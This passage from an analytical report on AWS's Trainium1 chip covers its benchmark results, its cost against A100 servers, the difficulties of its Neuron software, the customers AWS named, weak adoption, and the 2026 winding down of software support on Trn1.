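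| Hard reasoning (BBH) | 36.6 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 30.3 | 32.6 |
| Common sense | 59.5 | 58.4 | 61.3 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| World knowledge | 38.8 | 38.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| Reading | 72.5 | 70.5 | 72.4 | 76.5 | 77.4 |
| School mathematics | 9.4 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 11.0 | 14.6 |
| Programming, first attempt | 7.6 | 4.8 | 9.1 | 10.5 | 12.8 |
| Average | 38.0 | 34.8 | 37.4 | 39.6 | 42.7 |
| Training tokens (trillions) | 1.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

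It is fair to call HLAT "on par" with OpenLLaMA 2, but it did better than OpenLLaMA 1 and worse than Llama 2, which beat it on six of the seven tests.

The comparison with Llama 1 is closer. The Llama scores come from Meta's papers, and Meta tested world knowledge on a different, possibly easier-to-match subset of questions. *HLAT* suggests that differences in testing explain part of the gap in the common-sense and world-knowledge rows. Without those rows, HLAT averages 33.5 and Llama 1 averages 32.7, but HLAT trained on 80 percent more text than Llama 1 or either OpenLLaMA model.

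These comparisons don't isolate the chip's effect, because the models were trained on different data. Fu and colleagues ran a better check by training Llama 2 7B on the same data with both kinds of hardware for 10,000 steps, and neither server had a consistently lower error. Together with HLAT's respectable scores, this is good evidence that Trainium1 could train a 7B model properly.

#### Cost per token

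*HLAT* puts the cost of training on Trn1 at about 60 percent of the cost on p4d per token. Since Trn1's hourly price is 66 percent of p4d's, a simple calculation shows how much faster it must have been:

0.656 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.09

So Trn1 processed only about 9 percent more tokens per hour, although its peak speed is 22 percent higher. An earlier version of the paper put Trn1's cost at 54 percent of the A100's for the 7B model on 64 servers, which implies about 21 percent more tokens per hour, nearly the full difference in peak speed.

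The GPU baseline was a 7B model on four p4d servers. A small cluster usually loses less time to communication than a large one, so the small size probably helped p4d. *HLAT* had no 70B baseline on GPUs, so its cost result can't support a claim about the larger model. Fu and colleagues tested a 70B model on both servers, and the smallest saving in their study was 29 percent. But the two papers share several authors and used the same version of NeMo, so they aren't independent confirmation.

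### How much of the peak could users get?

At re:Invent in 2021, Amazon had promised a much bigger speed advantage. According to The Next Platform, DeSantis said that 130 Trainium servers could train GPT-3 in under two weeks, a job that would take 200 p4d servers. That would make each Trainium server about 54 percent faster than a p4d server. Fu and colleagues later found an advantage of at most 25 percent.

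The promised speed was also high in absolute terms. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token, so training GPT-3's 175 billion weights on the original 300 billion tokens takes about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. To finish in 14 days, each of the 130 servers would have to sustain about 2,000 TFLOPS, or 66 percent of Trn1's peak.

AWS's published measurements for the 20B model are far lower. Four Trn1 servers together processed 13.6 sequences per second, each 2,048 tokens long, or about 840 TFLOPS per server, 28 percent of peak. With 64 servers, each still ran at 97 percent of the speed it reached with four, so adding servers did not cause the shortfall. GPUs also fall well short of their peak in practice, so Trn1 could still beat p4d, but a budget based on the 2021 promise would have been far too low.

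Much of Trn1's speed came from software. Fu and colleagues found that letting the host processor prepare more work while the chips were busy raised throughput by 15 percent for Llama 2 7B and by 119 percent for Llama 2 70B. Without this change, the 70B model would have cost more on Trn1 than on p4d, even assuming the largest saving reported in the study. Two memory-saving techniques together raised throughput by about 45 percent in one 7B job. Individual compiler improvements typically added only 1 to 3 percent and took considerable effort.

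These gains make the launch claim harder to judge, because the benchmarks used a version of NeMo from August 2023, ten months after Trn1's release, and AWS's software had improved in the meantime. The first customers may well have saved less than the later tests suggest.

### What the savings depend on

AWS still lists Trn1 at $21.50 an hour on demand, the same price as in Watanabe's slides from April 2023. A customer who commits to a server for one year pays the equivalent of $12.60 an hour, or $7.59 for a three-year commitment. AWS used the three-year price when it advertised 3.2 million tokens per dollar for the 20B model. At the on-demand price, the figure is about 1.1 million.

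All the savings over p4d assume that p4d costs $32.77 an hour. Most of Trn1's advantage is its lower price, so a cheaper p4d would quickly reduce it. If p4d cost a third less, the 40 percent saving in *HLAT* would fall to 10 percent, and Trn1 would range from 19 percent cheaper to 6 percent more expensive in Fu and colleagues' tests. At the speeds *HLAT* measured, training would cost the same on Trn1 and p4d if p4d cost about $19.70 an hour.

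Trn1n is harder to justify on cost. At $24.78 an hour, it is 15 percent more expensive than Trn1, so a job costs more on it unless training time falls by at least 13 percent. A job that gains only 6 or 7 percent, as DeSantis's figures for a GPT-3-sized model imply, would cost about 8 percent more, though it would finish sooner.

The savings reported for users are smaller than the launch claim. Two Japanese customers reported savings of 20 and 33 percent, and AWS reported 30 percent for a team at Amazon Search. If these users had been paying list price for p4d, Trn1 was no faster for any of them, and its lower hourly price accounts for the whole saving.

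Simon's *Transformer training shootout, part 2* found Trn1 two to five times faster and three to eight times cheaper than NVIDIA's V100, the generation before the A100, on GPT-2, BERT-Large and an image classifier. DeSantis had said that p4d, the A100 instance, could do the work of three V100 servers on GPT-3. By that rough conversion, Trn1 would be anywhere from a third slower than p4d to two-thirds faster on Simon's tests.

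None of these figures comes from MLPerf, the industry's standard benchmark, in which companies train the same models to the same accuracy under common rules.

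## What software did it need, and who used it?

Most AI researchers write their models in PyTorch, a Python library, and most PyTorch code runs on NVIDIA GPUs through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. Trainium1 can't run CUDA programs. It needs the Neuron SDK, AWS's package of a compiler, a runtime, PyTorch extensions and developer tools. The SDK also supports AWS's Inferentia chips.

The launch post listed PyTorch and TensorFlow as frameworks that work with Neuron, but only PyTorch supported Trn1 in the first release, according to AWS's *Neuron 2.x Introduction at Trn1 GA*. In September 2024, AWS added beta support for JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch (AWS, 2024).

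### From script to chip

On a GPU, PyTorch normally runs each operation as soon as Python reaches it (eager execution). Trn1's launch software relied on PyTorch/XLA, which collects operations into a graph and runs them together. In the sample script that AWS published at launch, the programmer imports the XLA library and moves the model and data to an "XLA device", which on Trn1 means a NeuronCore. After that, when Python reaches a line such as `output = model(data)`, PyTorch/XLA records the operations and the dimensions of their results without calculating them.

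The recording continues through the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update, until the script calls `xm.mark_step()` to end the graph. Then:

1. The Neuron compiler turns the graph into a schedule for the core's engines and memory, and saves it as an executable file.
2. The runtime loads that file onto the NeuronCore and runs it.
3. For the next batch, PyTorch/XLA records a graph again. If it matches an earlier one, the runtime reuses the saved file.

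For data parallelism across all 32 cores of a large server, the programmer starts 32 copies of the script with PyTorch's standard launcher.

Compiling a large model can take many minutes, so this is only worthwhile if nearly every batch produces the same graph. Suppose compilation takes five minutes and a batch takes half a second. Training on 100,000 batches takes about 14 hours, and one compilation adds less than 1 percent. But if the batches come in 200 different lengths, as they easily can with text, the compilations take almost 17 hours in total.

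Each length needs its own compilation because the compiler fixes the tiles and their places in memory in advance. Programmers usually reduce the number of compilations by padding every text to one of a few standard lengths. With four lengths, the example needs only 20 minutes of compilation, though the chip wastes some arithmetic on the padding. At launch, AWS advertised support for changing dimensions, but PyTorch/XLA normally records every dimension as a fixed number, so the feature was probably of little use to ordinary scripts.

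Printing a value for debugging can also trigger compilation. If a script prints the model's error halfway through a batch, PyTorch/XLA hasn't computed it yet, so it has to stop recording, compile and run the operations recorded so far, and copy the result back. The rest of the batch becomes a second graph, and both graphs are new, so they need compiling even though the model hasn't changed. Printing after `xm.mark_step()` avoids the split. The launch software also had an "Eager Debug Mode" that ran a model one operation at a time.

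These problems most affect researchers who try many model designs, because every new design is a new graph. Chen and Patel (2026) write in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that Trainium has historically been great for inference but is not the best fit for research training, because researchers keep changing the architecture and need software that covers a much wider range of PyTorch features.

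### "Only a few lines of code"

AWS promised that users would need to change "only a few lines of code" and wouldn't have to adapt the model itself. This was true for the small model in the sample script, where two lines import the library, two move the model and data, and one ends the graph. Training on several cores takes a little more code, because the copies of the model have to connect to one another and average their gradients.

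Training a large model on Trainium requires custom code for tensor or pipeline parallelism. Hugging Face's *Supported architectures*, part of the documentation for the company's own Trainium software, gives the limit for training without that code as 16 GB, the memory available to one NeuronCore. Any model below the limit can train if it compiles. A model with a billion weights already reaches the limit, and AWS was advertising Trn1 for models with more than 100 billion.

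The custom code has to split the model's layers. Take two successive layers with weight matrices A and B, and a simple function f applied to each number in between. Cut A into a left half A₁ and a right half A₂, and B into a top half B₁ and a bottom half B₂. Then:

f(XA)B = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂

One core computes the first term and another computes the second, and they communicate only once, to add the results. AWS's distributed-training library, NeuronX Distributed (NxD), provides layers that work this way, along with tools for pipeline parallelism. But developers still have to add these layers to the model's code, divide up the attention heads, and split any saved weights to match.

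In September 2024, almost two years after Trn1 went on sale, AWS added NxD Training, a beta library with an interface compatible with NVIDIA's NeMo. The same release added support for training Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion weights on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Teams could start from AWS's versions of these models, but they still had to adapt their own architectures to Trainium themselves.

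Ricoh, the Japanese office-equipment maker, called its move to Trn1 "quite straightforward" in a testimonial published by AWS. It trained a model with 13 billion weights, far too many for one core. Ricoh's experience is consistent with Hugging Face's account if the company used an architecture that AWS already supported.

AWS also said users wouldn't need to think about number formats. The compiler handled them by converting FP32 matrix multiplications to a faster, less precise format by default. In December 2025, AWS turned the conversion off by default to improve accuracy and warned that FP32 models might slow down, according to the release notes in AWS (2026).

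### Programming the cores directly

Until September 2024, programmers had little control over how the compiler used the chip. They could add missing operations in C++, but could not plan the main engines' work. The Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI), introduced that month, lets them write Python functions, called kernels, that specify which data to copy into SBUF and which engine should process it.

Attention is one case where this can be worth the trouble. For a text of 4,096 tokens, one attention head produces 4,096 × 4,096 scores, which take up 32 MiB in BF16, more than SBUF can hold. Writing them to HBM and reading them back takes about 0.16 milliseconds, more than three times as long as the tensor engine needs to compute them. A kernel can instead process 128 rows of scores at a time. These take up only 1 MiB, so the core can use and discard them without sending them to HBM. The compiler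 may find this order by itself, but with NKI the programmer can specify it.

Kernels take skill to write, and a kernel used for training also needs a backward version. AWS also told users to update every existing kernel when NKI left beta in April 2026. Kernels that still used NKI's original module name stopped compiling with the next release, in May.

### The customers AWS named

The table summarises customer statements that AWS selected and published, mostly on its Trn1 product page. None includes enough detail for an outsider to check the claimed savings.

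| Customer | What it reported | Chip generation |
|---|---|---|
| HeliXon (protein drugs) | Hoped to cut training times and costs | Trainium1 |
| Money Forward (financial software) | Expected better speed and cost after "initial work" | Trainium1 |
| Stockmark (business text analysis) | Trained a Japanese model with 13 billion weights; 20% saving | Trainium1 |
| Watashiha (humorous chatbot) | Trained a Japanese model in 28 days; 33% saving | Trainium1 |
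| Ricoh | Trained a model with 13 billion weights in eight days | Trainium1 |
| Databricks (data and AI software) | Trained its MPT language models at low cost; no figures | Trainium1, with Trainium2 planned |
| Karakuri (Japanese language models) | Cut training costs by over 50% | Not stated, probably Trainium1 |
| Anthropic (maker of Claude) | Almost a million Trainium2 chips in use | Trainium2 |

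HeliXon and Money Forward were early customers, but neither reported a training result. Money Forward reported 97 percent lower latency for a chatbot running on the first Inferentia chip, not Trainium1.

Stockmark gave the most detail. It trained its model from scratch on 220 billion tokens of Japanese text, using 16 Trn1 servers. It reported that the model scored 0.813 on JSQuAD, a Japanese reading test, the highest among comparable models. Stockmark released the model for anyone to use, so others can at least test its quality.

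Databricks' statement is harder to interpret. Its subsidiary MosaicML had used NVIDIA GPUs to train the MPT models it released in 2023, so the statement presumably refers to other training runs, but Databricks gave no details about them.

Karakuri's statement appears on an AWS page that covers customers of several chip generations. Karakuri released a Japanese model with 70 billion weights in January 2024, when Trn1 was the only Trainium server that customers could rent. If the saving refers to that model, it applies to Trainium1. The saving is larger than any that Fu and colleagues measured against p4d, so Karakuri may have been comparing Trn1 with a more expensive GPU option.

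Poolside, which makes AI models for programmers, evidently used both generations. AWS credited it with a 72 percent performance increase on Trainium2 over Trn1.

Anthropic is the best-known Trainium customer, but it didn't choose the chips on their merits alone. Amazon invested about $4 billion in the company, and the deal required Anthropic to use AWS's AI chips, according to Business Insider's *Inside Amazon's Struggle to Crack Nvidia's AI-Chip Dominance*. When Amazon announced a second investment in November 2024, it said Anthropic would train and deploy its future models on Trainium and Inferentia. The large deployment that followed runs on Trainium2. Neither company has published how much Anthropic used Trainium1, if at all, so the later deployment is weak evidence about the first chip.

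Amazon may have been the largest user. AWS said Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, ran on more than 80,000 Trainium and Inferentia chips during Prime Day 2024. Trn2 wasn't yet generally available, so the Trainium chips were most likely first-generation. But Rufus used the chips for inference rather than training, and AWS didn't say how many of them were Trainium.

### Half a percent

In May 2024, Business Insider reported on confidential Amazon documents that showed much weaker adoption than the testimonials suggested. In 2023, AWS's largest customers used Trainium only 0.5 percent as much as they used NVIDIA GPUs. For Inferentia, the figure was 2.7 percent. Customers couldn't yet rent Trainium2, so the 0.5 percent essentially reflects use of Trainium1. It excludes smaller customers, such as the Japanese startups, but there would have to be a great many of them to change the overall result.

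An AWS spokesperson replied that the company's chips were still relatively new and that a decade of building up GPU capacity contributed to the "very large usage" of NVIDIA chips. The spokesperson said AWS measured success by total usage and customer feedback, and that both were "growing well".

Trn1 had been on sale for less than three months when 2023 began, so its usage started from a small base. The documents also described a GPU shortage at AWS that was delaying services and putting millions of dollars in revenue at risk. The shortage gave customers who couldn't get GPUs a strong reason to try the alternative, but some of the largest still refused, which the size of AWS's existing GPU fleet doesn't explain.

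Amazon's own teams also used GPUs. Its retail division built an image-generation model on NVIDIA chips in early 2024. James Hamilton, who in 2013 had urged Amazon to design its own chips, described a project that used 13,760 A100s.

### Why customers stayed with NVIDIA

The documents repeatedly name CUDA as the biggest obstacle. NVIDIA launched it in 2006, and programmers have built tools and libraries on it since. One document said Neuron's current state "prevents migration from NVIDIA CUDA", and Amazon expected only modest adoption until Neuron came closer to matching CUDA.

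The most specific complaint concerned fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). With ordinary data parallelism, a model with 7 billion weights needs 112 GB of memory on every core, seven times what a NeuronCore has. FSDP spreads the weights, gradients and running averages over all the cores, so with 32 cores each stores only 3.5 GB. The cores collect each layer's weights from one another just before running it and discard them afterwards. This adds network traffic, but the layers stay whole, so programmers hardly have to change the model's code.

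Meta, Netflix and other companies had asked for FSDP on Neuron and wouldn't "even consider" training on Trainium without it, according to one document. A team whose code relied on FSDP would have had to rewrite that code for a different kind of parallelism. HeliXon, for example, said in its Trn1 testimonial that it was using FSDP on GPU servers.

Snowflake, a data company and a major AWS customer, trained its language model Arctic on AWS servers with NVIDIA H100 chips. Its chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy, told Business Insider that Snowflake had designed the model's training around CUDA. Moving to another chip risked unexpected results, and a failed or delayed training run is expensive. He also thought NVIDIA might be "years" ahead in cost efficiency and performance. Trn1's savings over p4d would not have been decisive for a company already using H100s.

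AWS answered that it wanted to offer customers a choice rather than force them to switch, and that matching CUDA was not necessarily the goal for Neuron. The second point conflicts with the internal document that described adoption as dependent on "improved parity".

Business Insider published a second report based on internal documents in 2025. According to the summary in Telecomlive's *Amazon “grateful” on customer feedback on its AI chips vs Nvidia’s*, Cohere, which makes language models for businesses, found both Trainium1 and Trainium2 "underperforming" compared with the H100. Cohere also complained of very limited access and frequent service disruptions, but only with Trainium2. Stability AI, known for image generators, raised similar concerns, but the summary doesn't specify which chip generation they concerned. Amazon said it was "grateful" for customer feedback.

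Cohere's finding is unsurprising for Trainium1 because the H100 is much faster. A buyer would need to know how much the same work costs on each chip, but the summary doesn't include that.

### What still runs on Trn1

AWS has since replaced the software that made Trainium awkward for researchers with TorchNeuron, which runs ordinary PyTorch code in eager mode and supports FSDP. TorchNeuron entered public beta with Neuron 2.33 in October 2026, but AWS's *What is TorchNeuron?* lists only Trn2 and Trn3 as supported, so the feature that Meta and Netflix wanted came too late for Trn1.

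Meanwhile, AWS has been winding down the old software. The table shows the position on Trn1 in late 2026.

| Use on Trn1 | Status |
|---|---|
| Training with PyTorch/XLA | Unsupported since Neuron 2.30 (May 2026) |
| Inference with PyTorch/XLA | Critical fixes only since Neuron 2.31 (July 2026) |
| NxD Inference, the library for running large models | Dropped in Neuron 2.29 (April 2026) |
| JAX, NKI, the compiler and the runtime | Listed as supported in Neuron 2.32 (August 2026) |
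| TorchNeuron | Never supported |

AWS's *Neuron no longer supports PyTorch/XLA for training starting with Neuron 2.30* announces the end of PyTorch training, and AWS's *Torch/XLA support for Inference on Inf2 and Trn1 instances* (2026) describes the limits on inference. AWS's documents conflict on NxD Inference. In the release notes for 2.29, AWS told Trn1 users to stay on 2.28, but the support list for version 2.32 in AWS (2026) still includes Trn1. The explicit notice is more credible, and the list probably wasn't updated.

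AWS advises teams that use its distributed-training libraries to stay on Neuron 2.28 and PyTorch 2.9 until they are ready to move to TorchNeuron. Teams on Trn1 would also have to rent newer servers to make that move. Teams that stay on 2.28 can keep running their existing training code but won't get new features. JAX appears to be the only framework with current support for training on Trn1, which is little help to teams with PyTorch code.

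Trn1 servers remain available. In May 2026, AWS (2026) offered Neuron 2.30, the release that ended PyTorch training, in every region with Trn1 instances. The next month it added Trainium1 to ECS Managed Instances, according to AWS News Feed's *Amazon ECS Managed Instances now supports AWS Trainium and AWS Inferentia* (2026). This service runs packaged applications and manages the servers for the customer. AWS's Neuron release announcements up to November 2026 give no retirement date for Trn1.
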